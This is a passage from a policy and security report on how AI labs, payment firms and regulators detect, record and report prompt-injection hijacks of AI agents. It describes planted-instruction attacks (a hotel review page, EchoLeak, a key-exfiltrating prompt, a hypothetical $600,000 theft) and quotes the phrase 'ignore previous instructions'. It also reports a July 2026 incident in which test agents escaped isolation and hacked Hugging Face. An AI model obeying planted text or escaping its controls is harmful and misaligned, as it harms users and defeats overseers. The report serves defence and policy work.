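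| Confirmations | They record whether the user approved an action | Users approve actions without reading them |
| Refusals and interruptions | The user or the model may have noticed something odd | Users also stop agents that are slow or mistaken |
| Detector alerts | They mark text or actions that resemble known attacks | Most are false when attacks are rare |
| User complaints | They describe harm that someone noticed | They arrive late and often lack detail |

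The text an agent read is the most useful of these records. Anthropic warns in *How we contain Claude across products* that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". That is true if the log contains only the agent's calls, but if the lab also keeps the page or email the agent read, a reviewer can trace the call back to the planted sentence. For an agent that works by looking at the screen, such as the one described in OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the lab would have to keep screenshots.

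Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, so an approval is weak evidence that the user wanted the action. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. An interruption just after the agent opens an unfamiliar page may therefore be more informative than an approval.

### From a suspicious session to a fix

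Suppose a hotel review page contains hidden instructions for agents to email the user's itinerary to an outside address. A lab could find and fix the problem in five steps.

1. An automatic monitor flags a session. The user asked for a comparison of hotels, but the agent sent an email to an address that appeared only on a web page.
2. Software groups the session with similar ones. Five other users' agents tried to email the same address after reading almost the same wording.
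3. An authorised employee reads the relevant parts of the sessions and rules out innocent explanations, such as a researcher testing their own page.
4. Staff rerun the task with and without the planted text. If the agent sends the email in 12 of 40 runs with the text and in none of 40 without it, the text is almost certainly the cause.
5. Engineers block the address, then write variants of the attack and use them to train a filter or the model itself.

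Google follows a similar routine for the last step. Gavish describes how staff catalogue each new attack, reproducing it, checking it for duplicates and assigning it to an owner. A model then generates variants, and engineers keep some out of the training data to test the retrained defence on attacks it has not seen. Google responds to immediate threats by changing settings, for example to block a type of link, because this is faster than retraining.

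Finding an attack after it has happened protects only later users. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect web pages and tool results before the model reads them, and says a small, fast model can do this. The check delays every step and will still miss some attacks.

### What the labs have found

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all check live agents for planted instructions, but the new attacks on agents that they have described were found mainly in their own tests and by outside researchers. Their detailed findings from usage data are about misuse by users. A lab can respond to misuse by banning the account, but a ban would punish the victim if an outsider had hijacked the agent.

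OpenAI's attacker model for Atlas finds attacks on agents in simulation. It proposes text to plant, and a simulator runs the browser agent against that text. The attacker model receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, then revises the text and tries again, several times. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked and uses the same records to improve its monitors. The company says it can also feed in real attackers' techniques, but its example, the unwanted resignation letter, came from the simulation.

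OpenAI also monitors live use. When Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI says it can also update its automated monitors quickly when it uncovers a new attack. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion that con artists use on people. OpenAI may be basing this on researchers' demonstrations as well as on crimes, and it gives no count of either.

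Anthropic's main published tool for studying usage is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation while leaving out private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model titles each group. Staff can then browse the groups without reading the conversations. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial chats, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so analysing 10 million a day would cost roughly $4,900 a day at the same rate. Agent sessions would probably cost more, since they are often much longer than chats.

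Anthropic used Clio to find accounts that produced search-engine spam, generated explicit role-play from one shared prompt structure, or resold access to Claude. These were all cases of users misusing Claude. Anthropic also ran Clio on sessions in which Claude operated a computer, an ability it launched in October 2024. It used the results to refine its safety measures and act against accounts that broke its rules, but Tamkin and colleagues do not report any hijacked agents.

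Clio is poorly suited to finding hijacks because it looks for patterns across many conversations, and its developers say it isn't useful for rare behaviour. If one session in 100,000 contains an attack, a sample of a million sessions will contain only about ten. Clio may be more useful for checking other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues used it to find groups of conversations that Anthropic's misuse classifiers misjudged, including wrongly flagged résumé advice and *Dungeons & Dragons* statistics. The same method could identify the harmless tasks that most often set off an injection detector.

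Anthropic's threat reports also concern misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, Russian-speaking spies used AI agents to rebuild their malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic mentions in passing that criminals looking for easy targets use prompt injection against installations of OpenClaw and of LiteLLM, which routes requests to different models. This is evidence that criminals attack agents, but Anthropic doesn't say how many they hijacked. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources among its sources of leads, so not all its cases begin in telemetry.

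Google's defences for Gemini target attacks on agents. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (Google, 2025) describes classifiers that look for malicious instructions in a user's emails and files. The system can remove the bad content or block the whole answer. Other defences add instructions to keep the model on the user's task, remove suspicious links, ask the user to confirm risky actions and tell the user when Google has stopped an attack.

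These layers produce alerts from real use, but Gavish does not list usage data among Google's four sources of new attacks, which are human testers, automated testers, the bug bounty and attacks published by others. Google also built its classifiers from a catalogue that bounty researchers helped create. Such classifiers are likely to be best at recognising attacks that resemble known ones.

### Planted text on websites, in email and in shared code

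The largest public measurement of planted text comes from outside the big labs. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl archive for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. This produced 31,206 matches, of which reviewers confirmed 15,387 as instructions to AI systems. Most of the rest discussed prompt injection without attempting it. In the archive alone, 9,676 pages contained planted instructions, or about eight per million.

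| Apparent purpose | Instructions found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
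| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some instructions have several purposes. The disruptive group includes 157 attempts to run commands, such as deleting files or database tables. These attempts and the 13 attempts at data theft make up about 1% of the total. Nine of the 13 were only attempts to get the model to reveal its developer's instructions, and the other four were attempts to get secrets. If promotion is also counted as harmful, because it could lead someone to buy a bad product or hire the wrong person, the share rises to about 11%.

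Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models, giving each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text did so most often, in 8% of runs, while proprietary models did so in 0.6% of runs across all formats. In six runs, the model flagged the planted instruction but still followed it. The test measured whether models would abandon the summary. Because they had no tools, it could not show whether an agent would take an action such as sending money.

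Most planted instructions were in parts of the page that people don't see. Converting a page to plain text removes the evidence that someone hid them, so a lab that stores only the plain text would make its reviewers' work harder.

If about 1% of the affected pages contain dangerous text, then roughly one page in ten million does. At that rate, agents that ran 10 million sessions a day and read ten random pages in each would encounter about ten dangerous pages a day, and would usually ignore the instructions on them.

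The true number could be much higher, because agents don't read pages at random. The payment scam that Zscaler found used search rankings to attract agents. A page like that can also work without any of the phrases in the keyword search, and Khodayari and colleagues have no category for payment fraud. Their search could not cover pages behind a login or pages that show planted text only to AI agents. The archive also predates the growth in malicious text that Google measured.

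Google also had trouble with false matches. Most of its first results were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so it had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and then had people check the results. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found both harmless and malicious text.

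Outsiders can't search private email this way, so figures have to come from mail providers. Google scans messages for planted instructions before Gemini uses them, but its account of that defence doesn't include how many it found. A monthly total of detections, with the share reviewers confirmed, would be better evidence of the risk to email agents than any search of public websites.

For shared code, researchers have measured exposure more than attacks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are files of instructions that people publish for others' agents to use. It cites a survey of 142,836 skills in which 17,822, about 12%, referred agents to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Users had installed those skills 6.7 million times. The sources may all be harmless today, but whoever controls one could change it after thousands of people have installed the skill.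 The paper also cites an audit of 42,447 skills in which injection patterns were the most common weakness.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a lab's agents run 10 million sessions a day, and 100 of them contain an attack. A detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions.

- True alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

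Fewer than one alert in 100 is real because ordinary sessions outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to one. At five minutes per alert, the lab would need about 105 people working eight-hour days to review every alert. For half the alerts to be real, a detector with the same catch rate could wrongly flag only about one ordinary session in 111,000.

The total number of alerts is also a poor measure of how many attacks there are. If attacks rose tenfold to 1,000 a day, total alerts would grow by only 8%, from about 10,090 to 10,900. A lab that watched only the total might mistake this for normal variation.

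Combining signals helps. Suppose the lab also checks whether the agent sent money or data to a destination that the user hadn't mentioned, which happens in 80% of attacks and 1% of ordinary sessions. It then checks whether the user interrupted the agent or complained, which happens in half of attacks and 2% of ordinary sessions. If the signals are independent, requiring more of them has this effect:

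| Signals required | Attacks caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Detector and unexpected destination | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Detector, unexpected destination and user reaction | 36 | 2 | 95% |

The strictest rule gives reviewers almost no false alerts but misses 64 of the 100 attacks. The lab should therefore use the extra signals to decide which alerts to read first and keep the other alerts for grouping. If the 90 true alerts come from three web pages, reviewers can find all 90 by confirming one session from each page. Grouping should work well against copied attacks, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of planted instructions.

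In practice, signals are seldom independent. A developer testing an agent against hostile pages might set off both the detector and the check on destinations. If 20% of the detector's false alerts also involved an unexpected destination, instead of 1%, there would be 2,000 false alerts alongside the 72 real ones, so only 3.5% of alerts would be real. A lab has to measure this overlap in its own data before relying on a calculation like the one in the table.

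Looking for attempted attacks as well as successful ones also raises the share of alerts that are real. Anthropic reports that single attempts at prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time in one benchmark. At that rate, 100 successful hijacks would imply about 100,000 attempts. A detector that caught 90% of those attempts would produce 90,000 true alerts and about 9,900 false ones, so roughly 90% of its alerts would be real. Many attempts would be pranks, but a group of failed attempts can lead staff to the few that worked.

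A lab can't easily learn how many attacks its detector misses. In the first example, the ten missed attacks are hidden among almost 10 million unflagged sessions, so a reviewer would have to read about a million sessions to find one. Planting harmless test attacks and counting how many the detector catches is more practical, but this tests the detector only on the kinds of attack the lab's staff thought of.

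### Disputed payments

When an agent makes an unwanted purchase, the customer's bank may hear about it before the lab does. A cardholder who doesn't recognise a payment usually complains to the bank that issued the card. The bank can then start a chargeback, which reverses the payment through the merchant's bank. The lab normally has no part in this process, and the customer may not realise that an agent made the purchase.

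Chargebacks are a slow signal. A customer might see an early March purchase on a statement at the end of the month and dispute it in mid-April. By then the planted page could have been working for six weeks. Card rules often allow about 120 days for a dispute, so some complaints will arrive much later.

Many losses will never produce a chargeback. Few people would dispute the $3 licence in the Zscaler scam, and no bank can reverse a payment in ether. Chargebacks also occur without an attack, when people dispute purchases they made and forgot, or dishonest customers dispute purchases they wanted. Banks sort disputes into categories such as unauthorised payments and goods that never arrived, and a hijacked purchase could end up in either.

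Several disputes about one shop are more informative than a single dispute. Suppose customers normally dispute one agent purchase in 1,000. A shop with 40 agent purchases should have almost no disputes, so six would be a strong reason to read the sessions. The lab should also check how often people who shop there without an agent dispute their purchases. If they dispute them just as often, the shop may be cheating everyone and have no planted text.

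To make such comparisons, the lab needs information from banks or payment companies. A payment tool could attach a reference number to every purchase an agent makes. When someone disputes a payment, the payment company could, with the customer's permission, send the number to the lab, which could then find the session without searching through other purchases on the card.

### Attacks that monitoring misses

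Some attacks look like normal use even in a complete record. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with a request to read the employee's cloud keys and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with the user's instructions would have found no mismatch, because the request was in the prompt the user entered.

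Criminals can also hide by using a real customer's credentials. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes attackers who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Planted text that makes an agent recommend an inferior product is even harder to notice, because the agent makes no unusual tool call and the user may be happy with the purchase.

Labs keep no lasting records for some customers. Anthropic excludes organisations with zero-retention agreements from Clio, even for safety work. These customers may hold some of the data most valuable to attackers. A lab could still check their sessions as they happen and keep only a count of alerts, but reviewers would have no sessions to read when the count rose.

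When an agent runs on a user's own machine, evidence of an attack may be split between that machine and the AI company. If Claude Code runs on a laptop and the model runs on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic receives the text the model reads but doesn't necessarily learn what a command did on the laptop. If the user runs a downloadable model on the laptop too, no lab receives anything. The customer's security software may also miss what the agent does. Claude Cowork at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits what a hijacked agent can reach, and security software on the real computer could not inspect it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

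Where a check runs can matter as much as the data it uses. Anthropic's servers could not distinguish the researchers' file upload through Cowork from any other customer's request. Only the virtual machine had the information to tell them apart, so Anthropic added a check there that rejects any access key except the machine's own.

Privacy protections can also hide a new attack. Clio normally discards small groups of conversations because they could identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, gives the example of a minimum group size of 50. With that minimum, Clio would discard all the evidence of 20 different attacks on five users each. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum and lets a small number of authorised staff link results to accounts. This makes rare attacks easier to find but gives those staff access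 to more private information.

A lab can intrude less on users' privacy by reviewing the planted text separately from the user's conversation. If the text came from a public web page, staff may need only the page and the tool call that followed, with the user's name and request removed. Email is harder, because the suspicious text is part of a private message, and most of the messages a detector flags will be harmless.

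## Recording incidents and reporting them to authorities

A lab that traces a hijack in its own logs can protect its own customers, but other labs, banks and regulators can learn from it only if someone records the incident and shares it. Some reporting is voluntary, through databases that collect accounts from the press and the public. Laws in the EU and several US states also require companies to report the most serious incidents to an authority, but their thresholds exclude most of the harm a hijacked shopping agent could do.

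### What a useful record contains

An incident record can help others prevent a similar attack if it covers the system and version, the permissions it held, where the hostile text entered, what the agent did, what the victim lost, how long the attack went unnoticed and how the vendor fixed it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that reports name the exact model and system version and describe each tool. They also want developers to keep full logs of what the agent read and did, and to give them to investigators on request.

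One of their examples is EchoLeak, an attack on the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a user's work email. The table shows the seven items for EchoLeak, taken from their account.

| Item | EchoLeak | What a fuller record would add |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Microsoft 365 Copilot | The exact versions of the model and the software around it |
| Permissions held | Access to the user's inbox and confidential data | A full list of the tools and data within reach |
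| Entry point | An email containing hidden instructions | The email, and the prompts that the software built from it |
| Action taken | Copilot revealed private data without the user doing anything | Copilot's outputs and any written reasoning |
| Loss | Researchers extracted sensitive information | Whether anyone else had used the attack |
| Time to detection | Researchers reported it to Microsoft (no dates given) | When the attack became possible, and whether any monitor raised an alert |
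| Fix | Microsoft changed the product after the report | A log of the changes, and how often variants still work |

EchoLeak has a CVE number and public advisories, so it is well documented by the standards of ordinary software. But outsiders still can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for part of the user's request, or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. Both are plausible, since Khodayari and colleagues saw models flag a planted instruction and then follow it. Better labelling of outside text might help with the first failure but not the second.

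Ezell and colleagues call EchoLeak an incident, but the only data theft they describe was carried out by researchers demonstrating the attack. It could equally be called a convincingly demonstrated vulnerability, and its classification would depend on each database's definitions.

Companies also have to keep logs long enough for someone to request them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. If a customer disputed a purchase after six weeks, the 30-day log would be gone unless the session had already been flagged. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent can buy things, and also keeping details such as the contents of the shopping cart before and after the agent used it.

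### Four collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's incident monitor are public catalogues of harm involving any kind of AI. Two other collections come from the security field. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, which began in 2024, lets organisations exchange anonymised accounts of attacks and failures. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records both weaknesses in AI systems and incidents.

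| Collection | Who submits | Who checks | What it counts | Difficulty in counting attacks on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Anyone, and its editors also search the press | Editors | Alleged harms and near harms | No set of categories covers every entry |
| OECD monitor | Software gathers news articles | Largely software, with AI-generated explanations | Incidents, and hazards that could plausibly lead to one | The label for autonomy also covers social media feeds |
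| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Organisations that saw an incident | MITRE, which removes identifying details | Attacks on AI systems in use, and their failures | Reports go to contributors, not the public |
| AVID | Anyone | Its editors | Weaknesses, with or without a victim | A weakness and an attack are different units |

At the start of December 2026, the OECD monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. AIID's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July, according to Atherton (2026), who edits the database. The twelvefold difference comes mostly from their methods. The OECD's software picks up anything in the news that fits its broad definition, such as a Dutch data company's lawsuit against OpenAI for using its product database in training.

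Neither total shows how many entries concern attacks on agents. AIID hosts several sets of categories, but its editors have not applied any of them to the whole database, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The OECD labels systems by how independently they act, but a count of entries with its top label, for systems with no human in the loop, would include recommendation feeds as well as agents. One entry with that label is about Meta's content recommendations and teenagers' mental health.

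It is also unclear what counts as one incident. A single OECD entry from 14 September 2026 covers AI systems from both OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped controls and got into other organisations' systems, which a security team would treat as several events. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since there is no agreement on whether repeated failures of one model count as one incident or many.

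### Why the totals can't give a rate

A well-sourced entry in an incident database can show that a kind of harm occurs. If a company claims that no criminal would bother to attack its shopping agent, one confirmed theft through the agent disproves this. The number of entries doesn't measure how often the harm occurs, because it depends on what journalists cover and where the database's editors look.

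Atherton reports that AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three months after that. The last figure is 36% higher than the one before, but it includes a concentrated collection of reports from Kosovo and cases found by working through older coverage. In the previous quarter, Atherton had been searching Balkan and south-eastern European news for incidents missing from the database. The counts for past years also keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

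Turning a count into a rate requires knowing what share of incidents reach the database and how many agents are in use. Both are unknown, and wrong guesses can reverse the apparent trend. For example, a database might list 10 thefts through shopping agents in one year and 30 in the next, while the number of purchases by agents grows from 10 million to 100 million. The recorded rate would fall from 1 to 0.3 per million purchases. But if the press covered one theft in five in the first year and one in twenty in the second, the true number would have risen from 50 to 600, and the true rate from 5 to 6 per million.

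Companies could supply the number of purchases. Their own incident counts would be better than the press's, but still incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Classification errors also matter. A careful reader can correct one mistaken entry, such as the OECD's on the Zscaler payment scam, by opening its sources, but nobody can check the sources for 19,565 entries.

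### Legal duties in December 2026

Laws define a reportable incident much more narrowly than the databases do. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" must have led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so near misses don't count.

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), uses the term "critical safety incident". It also has four kinds:

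- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

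New York's RAISE Act copies these definitions but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to report major computer incidents since January 2025.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see the report? |
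|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | National market surveillance authority | Not by default |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not by default |
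| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | No, but the state must produce a yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | No, but the state must produce a yearly summary from 2028 |
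| DORA | A major incident in a financial firm's own systems | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major and 24 hours after it becomes aware, with fuller reports later | The firm's financial supervisor | No, but the firm must tell clients whose financial interests are affected |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report incidents. They can follow a voluntary code of practice, under which they also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Ezell and colleagues note that under a draft of the code, reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but the draft didn't explain how to carry out the analysis.

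In both US states, the reporting period starts when the developer learns of the incident. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). A lab with poor monitoring could therefore report an attack months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

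The reports may also contain little technical detail. California's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York's list is the same. A developer could answer these questions without giving the model's version, its permissions, the entry point or the fix. The European Commission's draft template for high-risk systems does ask for software and firmware version numbers. It also asks for an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean the date of the fix or the date when the harm stopped.

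Outsiders will see even less, because nobody can obtain California's incident reports through a public records request. CalMatters (2025) reports that even lawmakers may receive versions with trade secrets removed. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Members of the public can file reports through a confidential portal, but only about the same critical incidents, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

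### A theft of $600,000 through 3,000 agents

Suppose a fraudster plants an instruction on a product review page, and 3,000 people's shopping agents each send $200 to the fraudster's account, for a total loss of $600,000. All the agents use one lab's model, which is large enough to fall under every AI law in the table. Some of the victims live in the EU, and the attack happens after New York's law takes effect.

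| Rule | Must anyone report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably not | Shopping is not one of the high-risk uses |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Possibly the lab | The loss might count as serious harm to property |
| California SB 53 | No | The loss is far below $1 billion and nobody is hurt |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Same definitions as California |
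| DORA | Not if the lab runs the agent | The banks' own systems worked normally |

The conduct resembles a kind of theft that both US laws describe. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) includes "theft by false pretense" by a model without meaningful human oversight, and California's law uses the same words. A lawyer might argue that the fraudster was the thief and the model only a tool, but neither state would require a report in any case, because the loss is 0.06% of the threshold. At $200 per agent, the fraudster would have to hijack more than five million agents in a single incident to exceed it.

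The EU result is uncertain because the definition sets no minimum amount for serious harm to property. The lab could argue that losing $200 is not serious harm to any one victim, and an authority could reply that losing $600,000 in one attack is. If the authority is right, a lab following the code would have 15 days to tell the AI Office. The argument depends on whether the lab treats the thefts as one incident or 3,000. The databases have the same counting problem.

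DORA would matter more if a bank ran the agent, as Bunq runs its assistant, because a planted instruction would then have compromised the bank's own service. Under DORA's detailed rules, such an incident is generally major if it affects a critical service and passes two of several thresholds. One threshold is a cost to the firm of more than €100,000, which refunds of $600,000 would exceed. Another is an effect in at least two member states. A bank could therefore have to report within hours a theft that an AI lab would not have to report.

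In the United States, the first compulsory report might come from the fraudster's own bank. Banks must tell the Treasury about suspicious transactions that add up to $5,000 or more, usually within 30 days, and 3,000 payments of $200 from strangers should look suspicious. But the report would describe only the account, because the bank wouldn't know that a review page had caused the payments. The report is also confidential, so the lab might never hear of it.

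If the receiving bank had blocked every payment, nobody would have lost money and the attack would not have been a serious incident under the EU's definition. AIID could still record it as a near harm, and the OECD as a hazard. A security team would learn as much from the blocked attack as from the successful one, because the agents failed in the same way.

### An intrusion below California's threshold

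An incident in July 2026 showed how high California's threshold is. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and no outsider had hijacked them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that they found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

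California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned of it anyway, and OpenAI published an account. If an intrusion of the same size had drawn less attention, only the two companies might have known about it.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), in which he cited agents that had defeated security protocols. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the order asked state agencies for recommendations by 16 November on several subjects, including wider incident reporting. In early December, Newsom was planning another order to speed up new AI rules, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). An executive order can't change the definitions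 in SB 53, so lowering the threshold would require a new law.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One way would be to require reports of smaller incidents involving agents, such as linked attacks that cause at least $100,000 in losses, or unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. The first requirement would cover the 3,000-agent theft, and the second would cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Companies would have more reports to write and officials would have more to read, a burden that Sidhu and colleagues raise as an objection to wider duties. Asking for a short first report and a fuller one later could limit that burden.

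### What aviation and banking did differently

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have reported mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

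NASA's reporting system works because people who see a problem can report it at little risk to themselves. NASA has no power to punish them, and a report can protect them if the FAA finds out about a violation some other way. They also benefit from the safety alerts NASA sends out based on other people's reports.

The American AI laws have few of these features. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. The attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Penalties are needed to make companies report disasters, but they also give companies a reason to report only what they must.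 A separate confidential channel could collect near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely adopted system does this for AI.

Aviation authorities also know roughly how many flights take off, so they can turn a count of accidents into a rate. Aviation's voluntary reports have the same weakness as AIID's, because nobody knows what share of near misses pilots report. A confidential reporting channel for AI would therefore help explain how attacks work, but nobody could calculate a rate until labs published how many tasks or purchases their agents carry out.

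Banks share information for a different purpose, which is to stop attacks in progress. Since 1999 many have belonged to FS-ISAC, a membership body where financial firms exchange details such as the web addresses and malware criminals are using. The members compete for customers but face the same thieves, and a sender loses little by warning the others. Membership is closed, senders can stay anonymous, and markings on each message limit how widely members may share it. A bank that receives a warning about a web address can block it the same day.

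A fast response would have reduced the loss in the invented theft. If the 3,000 payments were spread evenly over ten hours, 300 agents would pay every hour. If the lab noticed after two hours and payment companies blocked the account an hour later, the fraudster would receive $180,000 instead of $600,000. Even DORA's four-hour deadline would not limit the loss this way, because the report goes to a supervisor and not to the companies that can block the account.

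AI labs could meet most of the banks' conditions. They could exchange planted text, web addresses and payment accounts without revealing how their models work. A few dozen templates account for most of the planted instructions that researchers have found, so one lab's warning would often help the others. Narayan proposes that New York pass confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would connect governments, but someone would still have to connect the labs with payment companies and with the makers of open-source agents, whose users have no lab monitoring their sessions.

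## Limiting losses when agents can spend money

Payment companies can limit the damage from an attack on an agent even before anyone detects the attack, because they decide whether money leaves the user's account. How much they can do depends on how the agent pays.

### How agents pay today

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that, after saving a card, the user must confirm every order with Face ID or a similar check. A summary shows the proposed purchase, its price and the card to be charged. The card network creates a payment token only after the user confirms. This token is a stand-in card number that expires and has its own security code, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the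 real card.

At first, OpenAI opened Wallet only to adult Pro subscribers in the US with eligible cards, a small part of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). It later expanded access to Dots, on 2 December, to include subscribers who pay $20 a month, and Dots can also buy things through other accounts that the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

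Meta's agent, Muse, has to get a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Users can also read a log of its actions, watch its browser, and take over or stop the task. Meta launched Muse in September 2026 and gave adults in the UK access in November. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

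Muse pays through other companies' services, including PayPal (PYMNTS, *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout*, 2026), Shopify's Shop Pay, and Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe. At more than a million businesses, Muse can use a payment method the customer has saved in Link. Elsewhere, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase. Konrad (2026) reports in *Data* that about 200 agents used Link by October 2026, up from about 70 in September.

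| Payment method | How the agent uses it | What limits a hijacker |
|---|---|---|
| Card saved with a shop | Checks out while logged in as the customer | The shop's own checks and the card's credit limit |
| Connected account | Pays through a wallet such as PayPal, Shop Pay or Link | Whatever approval the wallet or the agent's maker requires |
| Single-use card or token | Gets a substitute card number for one purchase | The amount, and often the merchant and an expiry date |
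| Bank transfer | Submits an account number and an amount | The bank's login checks and transfer limits |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Signs a transfer with the wallet's secret key | The balance, unless the wallet's software enforces other rules |

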